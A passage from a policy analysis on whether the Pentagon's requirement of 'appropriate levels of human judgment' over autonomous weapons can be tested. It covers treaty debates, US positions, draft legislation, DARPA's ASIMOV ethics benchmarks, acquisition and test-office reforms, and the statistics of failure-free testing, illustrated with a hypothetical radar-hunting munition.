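Many critics want a treaty instead. Human Rights Watch says more than 70 countries and the International Committee of the Red Cross consider new international prohibitions and restrictions necessary, urgent and achievable. Human Rights Watch would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without "meaningful human control". But "meaningful" is no easier to measure than "appropriate", and Tan calls the two terms equally ambiguous.

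Some campaigners think that reviewers could assess human control if told what to look for. *Evaluating human control* (2013), by the British group Article 36, called for a legal instrument with guidance on how to assess whether new weapons allow the necessary control. The group also wanted a legal obligation behind that guidance, because it did not trust national weapon reviews to be enough on their own. It objects that the terms are untestable as governments have left them, which is a weaker claim than that they could never be tested.

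### Why the United States chose a flexible term

American officials deliberately left the term "appropriate levels of human judgment" open. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the United States delegation (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, questioned whether "meaningful human control" was helpful, since other delegations had found it subjective. It preferred the American term because people shape a weapon's behavior throughout its development and use, not only at the moment of attack.

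The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) described the key issue as making sure that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the same paper: "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The right level can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare, situations and even functions of one weapon.

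This is a good argument against setting a single number for human involvement across the whole department. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the ship could be lost if a person had to approve each shot. The crew of the example munition has up to 30 minutes. A level that suited one would be too strict or too loose for the other. But that is no reason for the munition's own program to have no level to meet. A car's safe stopping distance depends on its speed and the state of the road, and engineers can still calculate it for a given speed and road.

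The American position also places much of the judgment before launch. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy, engaging specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon, as the example munition does. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment in this sense means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. The commander's choice of box, time limit and radar types therefore counts, as does the decision to launch. A test of whether an operator can stop a dive would not cover most of these decisions.

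Critics have since begun to worry about whether the clause will survive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that a Pentagon AI memo in January had "apparently removed" it. That seems wrong, because the Congressional Research Service still listed the requirement as current policy in late March. The revision the White House ordered in June is a more serious threat. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Secretary Hegseth in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if the new text curtailed human judgment.

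### What Congress would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the phrase more specific in its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), covered systems would have to allow human supervision and include ways to intervene or terminate. They would also need fail-safes that enable manual control, adequate monitoring data and records of how the system selected its targets.

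A test team could check every one of these. But NOTUS observed that the bill does not describe what human judgment would look like. Every item on the list is equipment that a person could use to exercise judgment, and an operator with an excellent display, a working stop command and full records could still approve every attack without thinking. The draft bill would also make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for showing that these systems function as anticipated, in a year when the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

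Senator Schiff's bill replaces "appropriate levels" with "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" and assigns these to a "designated commander", defined as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That answers one of the two questions from Human Rights Watch. Read literally, though, the definition could mean a general who oversees thousands of weapons and has never seen the munition's display. "Ultimate" is also no easier to measure than "appropriate", though it sounds stricter.

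### What testers can measure about people

The bill is more useful on interfaces. The display would have to separate the actions that operators must perform from those the weapon performs itself, and to report in near real time on the quality of the data the weapon relies on. The department's directive already requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. A program could combine these demands in one requirement:

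"After looking at the display for 5 seconds, at least 19 of 20 trained operators shall correctly state whether the munition is searching, diving or out of contact, what it will do next if they do nothing, and whether its position estimate is reliable."

Understanding the display helps operators only if the display contains the right information. Suppose it shows the munition's position and a recognition score. If the munition gives both an enemy radar and a weather radar a score of 0.94, no operator could tell the two dives apart, however well trained or rested. Testers can check for this problem before they involve ordinary operators. They could give radar experts recordings of what the display showed during 50 correct dives and 50 mistaken ones, and ask them to sort the two kinds with no time limit. Guessing would get about 50 right. If the experts sort only 55 correctly, more training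 for operators won't help, and the program has to add independent evidence such as a camera image.

Testers should next measure whether operators notice errors under realistic conditions. This is hard because errors should be rare. If 5 of every 20 dives in a trial are mistakes, operators will soon learn to expect them. In combat they might watch 199 correct dives before the first bad one, and by then they may have stopped looking closely.

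In a better trial, 22 operators would each watch 200 simulated dives, with one mistaken dive placed at random among them. At 40 seconds a dive, that takes each operator about two and a quarter hours, plus breaks. If all 22 stop the mistaken dive in time, the program can say with 90% confidence that operators like them catch at least 90% of such mistakes. The requirement should also limit how many correct dives they stop, perhaps to 2%, since an operator who stopped every dive would catch every mistake.

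These trials cover what happens after launch. For the decision to launch, testers could check whether commanders respond to facts that ought to matter. They could give 40 commanders the same mission request, half with a six-hour-old survey of civilian radars and half with a six-week-old one. If 18 of 20 approve with the fresh survey and 17 of 20 approve with the old one, the survey's age seems to have made little difference, either because the commanders didn't notice the date or because they didn't think it important.

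The program could fix the first problem by printing the date in larger type. The second is harder, because the commanders may have reasoned that civilian radars in a remote desert rarely move. Someone would have to decide how much weight the date deserved before calling that poor judgment, and the experiment can't determine that weight.

### Good scores do not settle whether the judgment was appropriate

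A decision made under good conditions can still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a U.S. Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a mountain firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through high-power scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

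Someone scoring Ramos's situation would have given him high marks for training, communications and information, since all his reports agreed. Those marks would not settle whether his judgment was appropriate. One could say that he decided reasonably on evidence that was wrong, or that after twenty hours of fighting he should have looked for some reason to doubt it. Ramos took responsibility at once and says that he got it wrong, but we can't tell from the result alone which description is right. Poor judgment can also lead to a good result, as when a commander launches the munition near a town without reading the survey and, by luck, hits only the enemy radar.

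Ramos concludes that machines should inform lethal decisions in close ground combat but not make them, because AI computes and does not judge. His own story fits this conclusion poorly, because a human made the mistake and he accepts that an AI system that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The story is better evidence that a program can't establish appropriate judgment by showing that a trained person with good information was in charge.

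### DARPA's attempt to score ethical performance

DARPA has tried to measure ethics more directly. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) asked researchers for benchmarks of how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The results would be "autonomy readiness levels" for each of the five AI principles, modeled on the readiness levels engineers already use for new technology. The program was to build the benchmarks and a simulator, but no weapons.

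Each team had to break the principles down into attributes, then into behaviors, then into "observables" that a computer can record, such as whether the weapon entered a keep-out zone. The team would then run the weapon's software through increasingly difficult simulated missions, for example by reducing communications, changing the rules of engagement or putting noncombatants next to a target. DARPA also wanted access to intermediate steps in the software's reasoning so testers could score its ethical decisions separately from its technical performance.

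DARPA set targets for the benchmarks themselves. By the end of the first 12-month phase, a benchmark had to handle 80% of the scenarios and return the correct level in 68% of trials when testers made small changes. Both targets rose to 95% in an optional second 12-month phase. In the call's example, testers run 50 similar scenarios, 30 of them get the same score, and repeatability is 60%. That measures only whether the scores agree, so a bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high would get 100%. Testers can tell whether a level is correct only if someone already knows the right answer, and in ethics people often disagree about the right answer. DARPA planned to have an outside group advise on ethical, legal and social questions, which might at least show where people disagree.

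The call also gives sample breakdowns of the principles. For "responsible", the sample behavior is that operators and systems "exercised due care appropriate for the given operational scenario". This still contains the word "appropriate" after two rounds of breaking the principle down. For "reliable", the sample behavior is the ability to disengage a misbehaving system, which the department's principles put under "governable".

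DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors that December: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Kitware (2024) reported that its contract was worth $3.9 million. The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". If both phases ran to plan, the program would finish around the end of 2026. DARPA does not appear to have said publicly whether the second phase went ahead, and the program page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, lists aims but no results.

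The most detailed published result probably comes from Kitware's team. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores software against the five principles. The paper does not name ASIMOV, but DARPA funded the work, some of its authors are at Kitware, and it uses the program's readiness levels. It also uses the Falcon simulator from Duality AI (2025), which had announced that it was joining the CoVar and Kitware teams.

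Diller and colleagues broke the principles into 43 attributes, 121 behaviors and 135 observables. They then tested a simulated quadcopter that searches an area for targets such as mobile radars, much as the example munition does. Across 215 configurations, they varied the direction of approach, how well the targets were concealed, how many civilians were present and how close they were. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had bystanders nearby, even in easy scenarios, and the team concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

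This finding is useful because a recognition rate would have missed the failure. The drone identified the bystanders correctly but then failed to take them into account. The finding also counts against the broadest version of the critics' claim, since a computer measured a morally important failure.

In the paper's example for detecting vehicles, "ethical difficulty" measures only how hard it is to see. Each condition gets a difficulty from 10 to 100, and the scenario's score is the lowest of these. A flight at 6,000 meters, eight hours from solar noon and in the thickest fog but without rain, would therefore score 10, the same as a low flight at noon on a clear day. The rule is meant to prevent a system from getting too much credit, but it gives very different tests the same score.

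A failure can even raise the score. When the system passes three observables with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, its score is the lowest of these, 30. If it fails the easiest one on the next run, that observable drops out and the score rises to 50, for an average of 40 over the two runs. A reviewer who saw only the score would think the system had become more ethical. The benchmark also reports "confidence", the share of observables passed, which falls from 100% to about 67%. This is not the statistical confidence that testers usually report.

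A program could sensibly use such scores to compare two versions of the munition's software or to find the kinds of situations where it behaves badly. But the scores come from simulation, which Diller and colleagues acknowledge cannot establish whether a physical kill switch works. The scores also don't show what level is good enough to field. Above all, this test scored a drone's software, while the directive's clause is about commanders and operators. The munition could reach the top level on every principle and still go to a unit whose commander approves every launch request without reading it.

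### Vague, contextual or moral

People who say that "appropriate" cannot be tested may mean that it is vague, that it depends on context, or that it is a moral term. Critics often conflate these claims, but each gives the requirements writer a different task.

A vague term has clear cases at each end and disputed ones in between. A commander who approves 200 launches in 10 minutes spends an average of 3 seconds on each, which nearly everyone would call too little. Almost nobody would demand a full day per launch. No experiment can find the exact boundary, but officials could set one, as legislators do with speed limits. They could decide that a commander may approve no more than 10 boxes an hour. Someone who preferred 8 could not show that 10 was wrong, but testers could still check the rule in an exercise. The program should treat such a limit as a minimum requirement, because breaking it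 shows that the judgment was inadequate, but a commander can follow it without giving any of the boxes any thought.

If the problem is context, the program needs several requirements instead of one. Tan lists factors that affect the right level, including the weapon's function, the time available, the environment and the ways it might fail. A program could use them to write something like this hypothetical scheme for the munition:

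| Where the unit uses it | What the commander approves | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Empty desert, survey less than 6 hours old | Up to five boxes in one decision | Supervises up to four munitions |
| Farmland with one or two civilian radars | Each box separately, after reviewing the map | Supervises up to two munitions and can stop any dive |
| Within 5 km of a town | One radar that the unit has already located | Supervises one munition and confirms the target before the dive |

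Testers could check each row and whether units choose the right one. The American argument that "appropriate" is flexible is convincing when a program has written such a scheme, but without one, flexibility is hard to distinguish from having no requirement. The 2018 paper explains why the entries should differ, but a program still has to fill them in.

The moral claim is different because more precision would not answer it. Someone may believe that a person should always decide whether a particular human being dies, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Test results showing 99% accuracy would not address this objection. Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people can rest on this kind of belief, and the case for the ban would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition of "meaningful".

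Even a moral conviction can produce a requirement that is easy to check. If officials accepted the ban, the specification could read "The munition's target list shall contain no class of person", and an inspector could verify the list in an afternoon. Officials would still have to decide whether attacking an occupied vehicle counts as targeting people, since mobile radars have crews.

Most moral decisions about the munition will be less absolute and will depend partly on facts. Suppose an official decides that a commander may approve a whole box without knowing which radars are in it, because the official expects operators to catch nine out of ten mistaken dives. No test can show that this was the right decision, but the program can record the decision, the official's name and the assumption about operators, and testers can check the assumption. If operators catch only six in ten, the official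 has to decide again.

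## The case for fielding first and setting requirements from use

The Pentagon's current leaders want much of this checking to happen after a weapon reaches the troops. They consider long cycles of requirements and tests dangerous in themselves, because units have to fight without the weapon while the enemy keeps changing. They think a combat unit should get an early version, find its faults and quickly receive a better one.

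Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out this approach in an AI strategy memo on January 9, 2026. The memo orders officials to remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification, and to weigh risks "as if we were at war" (Department of War, 2026). Three days later, Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX in Texas that barriers in these areas were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, official transcript). He did not specify whether he wanted faster tests or fewer tests.

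On both occasions Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is worse than "imperfect alignment", a phrase he did not define. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behavior matches what people want from it. If he meant that, he was accepting that a munition may sometimes attack things its commander did not intend. But in the speech the phrase came right after a complaint about slow committees, so he may have meant only that a project should start before every Pentagon office agrees.

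Hegseth also argued that nobody can write good requirements years ahead. He said the old system had "the hubris to assume that you can easily predict the future". The department's own autonomy guidebook makes a milder version of this point about autonomous behavior. Programs are also slow to deliver. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 79 major programs expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capability, up from an average of 10 years in 2019. A munition that took 12 years could arrive with a list of radars that the enemy had already replaced.

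Another set of invented numbers illustrates the argument about risk. Suppose that units without the munition send crewed aircraft against enemy radars and lose one aircraft in every 50 missions. At 100 missions a year, they would lose four aircraft during a two-year delay. If the munition flew those 200 missions instead, it would cause about one unintended engagement, at the earlier example's rate of 50 per 10,000 flights. Someone could reasonably prefer that to losing four aircraft, even though the rate is ten times the limit officials set in that example.

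But this comparison needs a decent estimate of the munition's error rate, which has to come from testing or use. It also includes losses that happen only in a war. If the two years are peaceful, no aircraft will be lost by waiting, and the program could use the time to reduce the error rate. Officials who weigh risks "as if we were at war" will tend to overlook this difference between waiting in peacetime and waiting in wartime.

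### Revising requirements with each version

The strategy calls for small teams that put AI in operators' hands, get feedback "within days not years" and send out updates faster than the enemy can adapt. It starts seven "pace-setting projects", which report progress monthly and must hold a first demonstration by users within six months. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting. Program managers must also insist on modular designs, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help.

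For the example munition, version 1 might recognize only four types of continuously transmitting radar. A unit flies it 30 times in exercises and reports that loading the keep-out circles around civilian radars takes 25 minutes, by which time the targets have often moved. Nobody had thought to write a requirement for loading time. Version 2 arrives six weeks later with one: "A trained operator shall load 20 keep-out circles within 5 minutes." This requirement is as testable as one written before development, and it addresses a problem that operators had.

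The idea is older than the current leadership. GAO describes a 2023 white paper in which a Pentagon test official expected requirements to change from separate key performance parameters to "system behaviors" that testers would evaluate continuously. GAO found that the department had not adopted this framework in policy or practice.

Feedback from units is much less useful for finding rare mistakes. Operators notice a slow menu on the first day. But if the munition causes 50 unintended engagements per 10,000 flights, a unit that flies it 100 times has a 61% chance of having none. The unit might report that the munition is safe. Even after a mistaken attack, the unit may not learn that the radar was civilian unless someone examines the site. A program could therefore let users shape the interface requirements, but it would still need deliberate tests for the limit on unintended engagements.

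The strategy's choice of metrics could make this worse. The strategy requires metrics for how quickly a system is deployed, how long each update cycle takes, how much people use it and how it affects the mission. Future funding is to depend mainly on use and mission effect. A munition that developers deployed and updated quickly and that units flew often would do well on three of the four metrics, even if it hit the wrong targets. CDAO could define mission effect to include mistaken attacks, but the memo does not require this.

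### Clauses that suit frequent updates

The 2023 directive already provides for changes to weapons after fielding. It requires rapid reprogramming, and a program that updates its software every six weeks would have far more evidence of that than one that had demonstrated it once. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the operating environment, the incoming data and the way units use the weapon, and a program needs that information for its next version anyway.

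Units can also try out prototypes before the second review. The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". A unit could therefore fly version 1 on a range without the approval for fielding. Launching the same prototype at a real radar in a war would be operational use, even if the program still called it an experiment.

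The strategy's phrase "continuous field experimentation" does not distinguish learning in exercises from learning in combat. Hegseth told the SpaceX audience that he wanted quarterly combat exercises and "learning from failure at every stop", and one of the seven projects is for faster simulation. Failures in exercises and simulations do little harm. Critics can fairly object that a rocket company loses a rocket when a test fails, whereas a munition that fails in combat may kill people who had no part in the experiment. That objection is much weaker if units do most of their learning in exercises.

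### Clauses under strain

The second senior review comes before any use in combat, but reviewers want to know some things that the department's leaders expect to learn from use, such as how tired crews handle the interface.

Later versions that go beyond what reviewers approved also need new approval. With a release every six weeks, the program would produce about nine versions a year. If each version needed a three-month review before fielding, version 4 would be ready before reviewers had approved version 2.

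The program could avoid most of these reviews by asking officials to approve a range of changes in advance. The approval might cover any air-defense radar type, if each update recognizes at least 90% of the radars on a hidden test set, mistakes no more than 0.5% of civilian radars for targets and does not change the area monitor. Such an approval would be of little use without numerical limits, so a program with frequent updates needs testable requirements even more than a slow one does.

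The retesting the directive requires after each change is harder to speed up. Automated simulation could probably fit within a six-week cycle, but a new operational test of the whole weapon would probably take longer.

Combatant commanders, who run operations in each region, must also use these weapons consistently with their design, testing and certification. That limits what units can do with their discoveries. If a platoon finds in an exercise that the munition also homes in on ships' radars, it can't use the munition that way in combat until testers have examined the new use. The munition may also need another senior review because its set of targets has changed.

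The Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements, might be able to waive some of these rules. But it is unclear whether it could waive the senior review or the testing requirement, because the memo does not mention the directive, which has its own waiver process for the review and none for testing.

In the speech, Hegseth declared that the days of "equitable AI" were gone and redefined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. The memo orders CDAO to bring existing AI guidance into line with it, but the 2023 directive still includes the equitable principle. A program manager might now hesitate to set a maximum error rate for each manufacturer's radars, although that limit concerns accuracy, not social policy.

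### Who writes the requirements

Until 2025, many important requirements went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), in which the Joint Requirements Oversight Council validated documents from the services. Patt, in *Pentagon's Joint Requirements Process Must Go*, called JCIDS a "crushing administrative burden" that held back modernization. In August 2025, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to close JCIDS within 120 days, returning the job of setting requirements to the services after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

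The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a version of the order dated November 7, directs the council to stop validating the services' documents, as far as the law allows, and instead rank the military's main operational problems each year. It also calls on the services to consider buying existing products before building new ones, and to give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for speed. The munition's program might then accept 84% recognition instead of 90% to deliver six months earlier.

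The order also left the directive's two citations of the JCIDS manual unresolved. One is in the requirements for the second senior review, where officials must verify that a weapon's safety features, cybersecurity and protection against tampering follow the manual. But the Joint Staff was to rescind the JCIDS manuals within 120 days, which means by early March 2026 even if that period began in November. The order specifically removes references to JCIDS from the 5000 series of directives, which does not include Directive 3000.09. Its broader instruction to update "all relevant policies" might cover the directive, but the 2023 text still cites the old manual.

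The change also weakens one of the 2021 tenets, which relied partly on the council to get responsible AI into requirements. Each service must now do this for most of its own weapons. A service official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) welcomed the extra speed but questioned whether it was "in the right direction."

At the start of July 2026, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had also ordered a new post, a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, which could cover the example munition. It is unclear how much say the manager will have over requirements or tests. A manager who controls both a munition's requirements and its schedule will be tempted to relax the requirements when the schedule slips.

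### Who checks the results

Frequent releases postpone work until after fielding, and the directive gives much of this work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, including setting standards for collecting data from fielded weapons. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the Director's office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work. Hegseth promised savings of more than $300 million a year and kept the office's statutory duties.

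The office has since regained some staff. It had 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, according to figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) instead puts the original staff at 94 people, including military personnel, and an August 2026 letter from lawmakers, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), puts it at 126 civilian positions. The land warfare group, which might oversee an Army version of the munition, has recovered less than the office as a whole, going from 19 positions to 4 and then to 5.

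GAO reports that the number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. A munition the office does not oversee must still undergo the directive's tests, but mostly its own service would check the results. Officers who remained told GAO that they had more programs to cover, or programs outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. These officers have an interest in a larger office, but GAO also concluded from its own review that the cuts had left the office less able to oversee programs. The end of contractor support disrupted access to test data for about two months.

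Some of the officers also worried that the services could use the middle tier of acquisition, a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, to avoid certain operational tests. Only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter. The lawmakers also wrote that the department had given no analysis to justify the cuts and that by the end of July it had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website.

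Supporters of the cuts can reply that the services have their own test organizations and that a second layer of review slows them down. GAO credits the reorganization with streamlining some processes. But a service that wants its weapon quickly is not an independent judge of whether the weapon is ready, and frequent updates require it to make that judgment many times.

### Testing within a faster cycle

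GAO's December 2025 review of testing policy partly supports each side. It agrees with the department's leaders that the usual sequence is too slow, because testers often find faults only after engineers have finished the design. It recommends following successful companies, which build a basic working version, test it, get users' opinions and improve it in repeated cycles. But GAO also compares testing to a canary in a coal mine, because programs begin with optimistic assumptions and tests then reveal problems that were already there. If the department removed the tests, troops would find those problems instead.

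GAO's alternative is to involve testers sooner. Officials on nearly half of the eight programs it examined had not asked testers for advice when planning how to develop and buy the weapon. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. If the first contract for the munition gave testers the recognition software and flight recordings, they could start testing each new version immediately.

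GAO had largely completed its review before Hegseth ordered another overhaul of acquisition in November 2025, which included less test oversight, and it did not assess that order. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, but the lawmakers complained in their August 2026 letter that the department had not yet addressed any of them. The rejected recommendation was for Navy testers to set up formal agreements for continuing feedback from users. The Navy replied that its policy already has programs consult fleet operators about a weapon's tasks and test conditions. GAO did not consider that equivalent, because the policy does not guarantee users a say throughout testing. Operators might help choose the munition's test conditions and still have no assured way to get a 25-minute loading time fixed in the next version.

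## Can testing show that a weapon will function as anticipated?

A program can write "no more than 1 unintended engagement in 1,000 flights" in a few minutes, but the requirement is testable only if a test team could fly enough to tell a munition that meets it from one that doesn't. People first disagree about whether testing can show that a weapon meets such a requirement, and part of their disagreement is a matter of arithmetic. Those who want a threshold behind every clause think a well-planned test usually can. Those who prefer an assurance case doubt that tests alone can do so for the rarest and worst failures. The department's current leaders expect to learn much of the answer from use.

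### How many flights a rare failure takes

Suppose the example munition fails on a fraction p of its flights, and that the result of one flight has no bearing on the next. The chance that one flight goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n flights in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. A bad munition can get lucky, so the testers fly until luck becomes an unlikely explanation. For a confidence level C, they need enough flights that a munition with failure rate p would get through them all without a failure with a probability of at most 1 − C:

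(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

They then take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − p). That number is negative, so the inequality reverses:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the required number of flights without a failure is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, which rounds up to 299. The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were 1% or worse, no more than 5% of such test campaigns would end without a failure. It does not mean that this munition has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%.

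| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Flights needed with no failures | Flights needed if one fails | Flights needed with no failures, separately in 36 combinations of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 10,764 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 107,820 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 1,078,416 |

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, estimates the number of tests needed when the failure rate is small by dividing a fixed factor by that rate. The factor is about 3 for 95% confidence and 9.21 for 99.99%. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.99% therefore takes only about three times as many test flights, while showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. A program that can't fly enough tests should first reconsider the failure rate it has promised.

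Allowing one failure raises the first figure from 299 to 473, because the testers must also count the chance that a bad munition fails exactly once. They must choose between the two plans before they start. If they plan for 299 flights, see one failure and then extend the test to 473, they have given the munition two chances to pass, and their real confidence is about 92%.

A strict test also rejects some good weapons. A munition that fails on 0.1% of flights, a tenth of the 1% allowed, has only a 74% chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. Its chance of passing rises to 92% under the plan that allows one failure in 473 flights. The extra 174 flights mostly protect the contractor from bad luck, so the contractor and the Pentagon may disagree about who should pay for them.

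Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon meets the limit used earlier in the assurance case, 1 unintended engagement in 1,000 flights, would take 2,995 flights with no unintended engagements. At $40,000 per flight, the test would cost about $120 million. Ground testing is cheaper, but the number of runs is limited. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a study by a Pentagon-sponsored group of universities, examined facilities for testing electronic warfare systems that use AI. These facilities are booked all year, and most test campaigns there last a few weeks and include "just a couple thousand runs". At 95% confidence, 2,000 runs without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 0.15%.

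The directive's wording changed from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023), of CNAS, called a softer requirement. It is softer, but if officials took "sufficient" to mean 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, no munition program could afford the test flights.

### Flights that don't count as separate trials

The formula works only if the flights are independent. Suppose the team makes its 299 flights over 13 days, 23 a day, past the same civilian radars parked in the same places. If the cause of a mistake, such as the way signals reflect off wet ground, tends to last all day, the team has effectively run only 13 trials. At 95% confidence, 13 days without a mistake would rule out only the possibility that mistakes occur on more than 21% of days. Replaying one recorded signal 299 times would be worse, because unchanged software would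 give the same answer every time.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyzes what testers can conclude when they aren't sure that their trials are independent. In one of its cases, on self-driving cars that have had a few scattered failures, a strong enough prior suspicion of correlation reduces confidence in the claimed failure rate to zero, however many trials follow. A program in that position would have to vary the days, sites and radars in its tests, because more flights of the same kind would not help.

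Engineers have long used failure-free tests for expensive mechanical and electrical products. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), which applies the method to software that sorts things into two classes, cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The formula above gives 22, so the smaller figure presumably relies on extra information, such as how a part wears out. Recognition software doesn't wear out, so the munition's program couldn't reduce its number of runs in the same way.

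The paper also points out that developers may already have tuned a system to pass. A contractor could do that here by raising the munition's attack setting, so the same trials also need to include enemy radars and require the munition to recognize a minimum number of them.

### Counting what people already know

The formula doesn't account for what was known about the munition before the first flight. Bayesian methods start from a stated belief and revise it with each result. Suppose reviewers think there is an 80% chance that the munition never makes a certain mistake and a 20% chance that it makes the mistake on 1% of flights. After 156 flights without the mistake, the chance that the munition has the 1% error rate falls below 5%. Reviewers who started at 50-50 would need 293 such flights to reach the same level.

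The difference of 137 flights comes entirely from the reviewers' opinion, so the program has to show that the 80% is based on more than the contractor's optimism. A mathematical proof about the area monitor might justify it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a deliberately cautious version of the method and says it could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount, provided people already have fairly high confidence in the cars.

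The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational testing of all weapons, encourages this. It describes improved sequential testing with "Bayesian or similar inference methods" as critical. It also calls for using results from contractors' trials, developmental tests and military exercises wherever possible. A formal scoring process determines which of those results are good enough, and must check whether later hardware or software changes have affected them. That check matters a great deal for a munition with a new version every six weeks. A program could reach 299 flights by adding up 100 flights from each of three versions, but the total is meaningful only if the updates did not change the relevant behavior.

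Airliner certification shows another way to reduce the number of trials needed. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new type of airliner might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million flights in service. No test program could cover a type's whole lifetime, but regulators need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next period, when the fleet is larger.

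A service could release the munition in the same way. At a rate of 1 unintended engagement in 1,000 flights, the first 50 combat flights carry about a 5% chance of one, whereas 5,000 flights would produce about five. But experience is harder to build up with munitions than with airliners, which fly every day and whose crashes people notice. Munitions may spend years in their crates and then fly by the thousand within a few weeks of a war starting, before anyone has the experience that was supposed to justify using so many.

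### Pooling results across conditions

The 36 combinations in the table could come from four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and three states of enemy countermeasures (none, jamming and decoys). Showing a failure rate below 1% separately in each combination takes 299 flights per combination, or 10,764 in total. If the program pools the results, it needs 299 flights in total, eight or nine per combination.

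The pooled result describes an average, so it applies to a war only if the munition fails equally often in every combination or the combinations occur in the same proportions as in the test. Suppose the munition never fails in 35 of the 36 combinations but fails 10% of the time in the other, which is fog, in wooded hills, with decoys present. Its average failure rate is 0.28%, below the 1% limit. With eight flights in that last combination, it has a 43% chance of completing the whole test without a failure. The program's claim about the average would be correct, but it would badly mislead a unit facing decoys in foggy, wooded hills.

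Testing each combination separately has the opposite fault. A program that required a perfect record in every combination would reject nearly every weapon worth having. The good munition from the earlier example, with a failure rate of 0.1% everywhere, has a 74% chance of passing in any one combination but only about 1 chance in 48,000 of passing in all 36. The tests would also take more than 10,000 flights.

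Statisticians can compromise by assuming that the effects of terrain, weather and countermeasures add up. They then estimate 8 numbers instead of 36, and each flight in fog tells them more about fog's effect in every combination. But the assumption fails if a particular combination causes special trouble, which is likely with machine learning. The department's own AI test manual warns that these models commonly have "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on operating conditions.

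The Acquisition Innovation Research Center recommends adaptive designs, in which testers start with a few widely spread trials and add more where the results are erratic or wrong. For the munition, two odd results in foggy woods would lead testers to fly 40 more trials there. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses with few flights. But the simple formula no longer applies, because testers add trials where problems have appeared, and the failure rate they see will probably be higher than the rate a unit would see.

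### An enemy who has watched the weapon

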